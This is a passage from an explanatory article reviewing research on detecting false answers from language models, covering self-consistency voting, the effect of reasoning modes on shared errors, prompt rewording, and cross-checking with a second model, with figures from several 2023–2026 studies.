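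The probe did best because activations can differ between true and false answers even when every sample has the same text. However, it needs labeled examples, and its advantage shrank when the researchers trained it on one question set and tested it on the other. In that test, it scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors.

### Strong agreement on hard questions

A detector can also miss a false answer when the samples are not unanimous. Ding analyzed 265,000 samples from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Each run drew 50 samples per question, with questions taken from either GPQA Diamond or the AIME mathematics competition. The rank correlation between the share of samples that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt style and benchmark. Agreement was informative in every combination, but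 it was a weak guide on GPQA, where no correlation exceeded 0.38.

The largest model, gpt-4.1, had the weakest correlation between agreement and correctness. On the same GPQA questions, its average agreement was higher than that of the smaller gpt-4.1-mini (0.89 against 0.82), but its most common answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). When agreement was at least 80%, its answers were still wrong 48% of the time.

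Many of these errors recurred across runs. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong in every run, with at least 80% agreement and at most 30% of samples correct. On several questions, all 50 samples gave the same wrong option in every run, across different models and prompts. This is only modest evidence that the errors recur, though, because on average only two or three people ran each question.

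The data are also limited because the participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used. Some GPQA questions may also have an ambiguous or wrong answer key. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions, with a recorded version of each model and 20 samples per question. The larger model reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and the smaller one on 63%, but each was right 48% of the time. This confirmed that the larger model's samples agreed more often without being more accurate, but the test was too small to confirm the difference in correlation.

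Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding drew 50 samples for each of 48 questions in the original order and 50 more in each of two shuffled orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for gpt-4.1-mini, and on 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. A prompt lists the options in the same order for every sample, so more samples only reinforce this bias, while shuffling the options can expose it. Shuffling can also lead a model to contradict its true answers. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the confidence intervals overlap.

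Asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate among its GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement among samples from 39% to 28%. Ding didn't test models trained to reason at length before they answer, as most leading models now are.

### What reasoning does to wrong answers

A reasoning model usually differs from an ordinary one in training data, size and other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing the two. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, instead used Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem in each mode, for 1,171 problems from five benchmarks.

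The main measurement is the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, this chance is

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. If five wrong samples split three-one-one, the result is 6/20, or 0.3. The table gives the averages over problems with at least two wrong samples.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
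|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also solves many problems, so the remaining errors might come from a different, harder set of problems. To check whether this explained the increase, Althoubi looked only at problems where both modes produced at least two wrong samples. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems to analyze.

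Reasoning also left fewer problems where the spread of wrong answers could affect the vote. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right averaged 37% without reasoning and 14% with it. On the other problems, the right answer wins the vote almost regardless of how the errors are distributed. The two effects roughly cancel, so neither would be visible in a plot of voting accuracy.

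Althoubi measured how well agreement among samples separates right from wrong answers. On MATH-500, switching reasoning on lowered agreement's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.92 for the 8B model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the 32B model. On the other four benchmarks combined, it fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model. Agreement remained a useful signal but became somewhat weaker. It did better without reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks, and the differences on single benchmarks were within the margin of error.

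The effect of reasoning on a detector's recall can only be inferred, because Althoubi didn't test detectors at a fixed threshold. When two samples for a MATH-500 problem are both wrong, the 8B model's answers differ 62% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. With reasoning, an extra wrong sample is therefore less likely to contradict a wrong main answer. Reasoning could even lower both recall and the number of undetected errors. If it reduced a model's errors from 300 to 100 and its self-consistent errors from 60 to 40, fewer false answers would go undetected, but the ceiling on recall would fall from 80% to 60%.

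When a model's samples agree on a false answer, token probabilities may not reveal the error either. Althoubi trained a classifier that combined six signals, including the probability of the answer's tokens. A high probability counted as evidence of a right answer for the 8B model with reasoning off, but as evidence of a wrong one for the 8B model with reasoning on and for the 32B model in both modes. A developer who tunes such a detector on one model or mode therefore has to test it again on another.

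### Why wrong samples agree

A model may be so likely to give a particular wrong answer to a question that independent samples agree on it. Samples may also agree on a wrong answer because the wording of their shared prompt leads to it. More samples from the same prompt won't reveal either kind of error, but a differently worded prompt can reveal the second.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement a fixed preference can explain. For each run whose most common answer was wrong, they used the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent samples with those probabilities and compared the agreement in simulated and real runs.

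The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA, but only 59% to 78% on AIME. It can underestimate agreement when different runs favor different answers. Suppose three people's prompts lead a model to three different wrong answers, each repeated in all 50 samples. The real agreement is 100% in every run, but the simulation predicts each run from the other two, which are evenly split between two answers, so the simulated agreement is only about 56%. When the researchers allowed the model's answer probabilities to vary between runs, the simulation predicted more agreement on AIME than the real runs had. Differences between runs could therefore explain the gap, though this doesn't prove that they caused it.

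The same researchers also sampled five open-weight models with a fixed procedure, drawing four runs of 32 samples per question. For these models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on both GPQA and AIME. The researchers attribute an excess of up to 6% to errors in estimating the preferences from only three other runs. More samples from these models would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong preference. The contrast with GPT-4.1 may come from the models or from the mixture of prompts in Ding's data, which the study can't separate.

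### Consistency across prompts

A model can keep nearly the same accuracy when the prompt changes and still give different answers to many questions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi tested 16 models, none newer than Llama 3 8B, on several versions of the same multiple-choice questions. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the options, reordered the examples in the prompt or paraphrased the text. On the medical questions in the Med-HALT benchmark, Llama 2 13B Chat had an accuracy of about 35% in every version, but it changed its choice between versions on about 60% of the questions.

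On TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, most errors stayed the same across prompts, while on Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, many changed. But medical errors can persist too. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline in every version of a question about a pregnant patient being tested for Lyme disease, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin was also an option.

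Ganesh and colleagues then asked whether detectors respond more to consistency across prompts or to truth. They calculated four scores from the original prompt, including one similar to SelfCheckGPT's. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, then those of consistent and inconsistent answers. Across three benchmarks, the difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was statistically significant at the 5% level in 11 of 12 tests, while the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in only six.

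The exception was the SelfCheckGPT-like score, which, on questions about Wikipedia text, separated right from wrong answers more clearly than consistent from inconsistent ones. These tests compare averages for whole models, so they don't measure how well a detector judges a single answer. The much lower AUROC scores in *Too Consistent to Detect* are more direct evidence that detectors that compare samples depend on inconsistency.

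### Rewording the question

If an error depends on the prompt, rewording the question may expose it. In an example from *SAC3* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether 3691 is a prime number. It repeatedly answered no, giving false factors such as 7 and 13. When they asked instead whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model correctly answered yes.

The method has a language model write ten versions of the question and checks that each has the same meaning as the original. The model under test answers each version once. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original pair, because the right answer to a reworded question may be "no" where the original answer was "yes". The suspicion score is the share of new pairs that don't match the original.

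Using ten reworded questions instead of ten ordinary samples raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.71 to 0.77 on Natural Questions. Most of the gain came from the first five versions of the question. Rewording uses about the same number of answers, but writing and checking the new questions takes extra computation.

The method did even better on two artificial sets of questions, but those results are hard to interpret. The AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.99 on questions about prime numbers, and from 0.56 to nearly 1 on questions about whether a US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer was always yes in the first set, because every number was prime, and always no in the second. The researchers wrote the false answers. A model that answered yes to every reworded question about primes would therefore give the detector a perfect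 score, even if it couldn't recognize a prime.

Changing the start of the answer can have a similar effect to rewording the question. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, made an older GPT-3 model begin its answer with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Depending on the phrase and the question set, 83% to 90% of true answers stayed the same, compared with 33% to 48% of false ones. A single new answer thus revealed at least half of the errors, but the other false answers didn't change. Phrases that expressed doubt didn't reveal more errors than those that expressed certainty.

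### Asking a second model

A new formula for comparing the same samples is unlikely to help much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict errors from all the pairwise entailment scores among ten samples. The network's performance is an estimate of how well any detector could do using only those scores. The best existing detectors performed almost as well, so further improvement needs information beyond those scores.

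One method compares ten samples from a second model with the first model's samples. If the second model were always right, the average match between the two sets would estimate the chance that the first model's answer is true. Real models make mistakes, but the comparison still helped. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the AUROC rose by up to 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions, averaged over the models whose answers it checked. Even a weaker second model improved detection when the score combined agreement among the first model's samples with agreement between the two models.

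To save computation, Xue and colleagues also designed a version that runs the second model only when the first model's agreement is neither very high nor very low. To keep 95% of the improvement, this version still had to run the second model on 72% to 87% of the questions, depending on the dataset. It also accepts answers with very high agreement without running the second model, so it can miss self-consistent errors. A detector aimed at those errors would need to run the second model on answers with high agreement.

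*Too Consistent to Detect* tests whether a second model helps detect self-consistent errors. It feeds the question and the first model's answer into the second model, trains a probe on the second model's activations, and combines this probe's score with that of a probe on the first model. On self-consistent errors, the AUROC rose by 0.06 on average, to between 0.81 and 0.93. With probes trained on one question set and tested on the other, the average gain was 0.08.

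The second model only has to read the answer once, without generating samples. In one test on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen itself. This suggests an open model could help check answers from a commercial model whose activations are not available. But someone still has to label true and false answers to train the probe, and the study didn't test this approach on such a commercial model.

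### When both models make the same mistake

A second model can expose a self-consistent error only if it doesn't make the same error. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This figure leaves out questions where Llama gave that answer in most but not all of its samples, so comparing the two models may miss a larger share of the errors.

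Models appear to share wrong answers more often on hard multiple-choice questions. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and counted how often the models' most common answers were both wrong and identical. The expected share of these matches accounts for how often each model chose each wrong option.

| Compared with gpt-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
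|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The result for Opus could be due to chance, but the results for Haiku and Sonnet are unlikely to be. If gpt-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, as it was in the larger study, Haiku and Sonnet each repeated about 40% of its errors and Opus about a quarter. Within each of the two models, the samples also agreed strongly on these shared errors. All four models were wrong on six questions, although the answer key may be wrong for some of those. On one of them, the key lists B and every model answered D.

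The overlap between the two models' errors limits how many more false answers a second model can reveal. In the earlier population of 1,000 answers, with 600 true ones, 300 unstable errors and 100 self-consistent errors, the agreement-threshold rule reaches a recall of 75% and a precision of 100% with enough samples. Suppose the detector also flags every answer that differs from a second model's usual answer, and that the second model contradicts 60 of the true answers. If the second model repeats ten of the self-consistent errors, recall rises to 98% and precision falls to 87%. If it repeats 40 of them, recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 86%.

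A second model can also fail to reveal a false answer because it refuses to answer. On the senator questions, both models that Zhang, Li and colleagues used as checkers often refused for lack of information. In a test where every answer was false, asking reworded questions alone detected 97% of them. Adding the better of the two checkers lowered this to 86%, because a refusal, unlike a correct answer, didn't count as a contradiction.

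When every available model repeats the same error, finding it requires evidence from outside the models. Ganesh and colleagues supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, which made more answers both correct and consistent across prompts. Many other errors that had been the same in every version of the prompt began to vary, because different wordings retrieved different passages. Those answers were still wrong, but a detector that compares answers to reworded questions could now find some disagreement among them.
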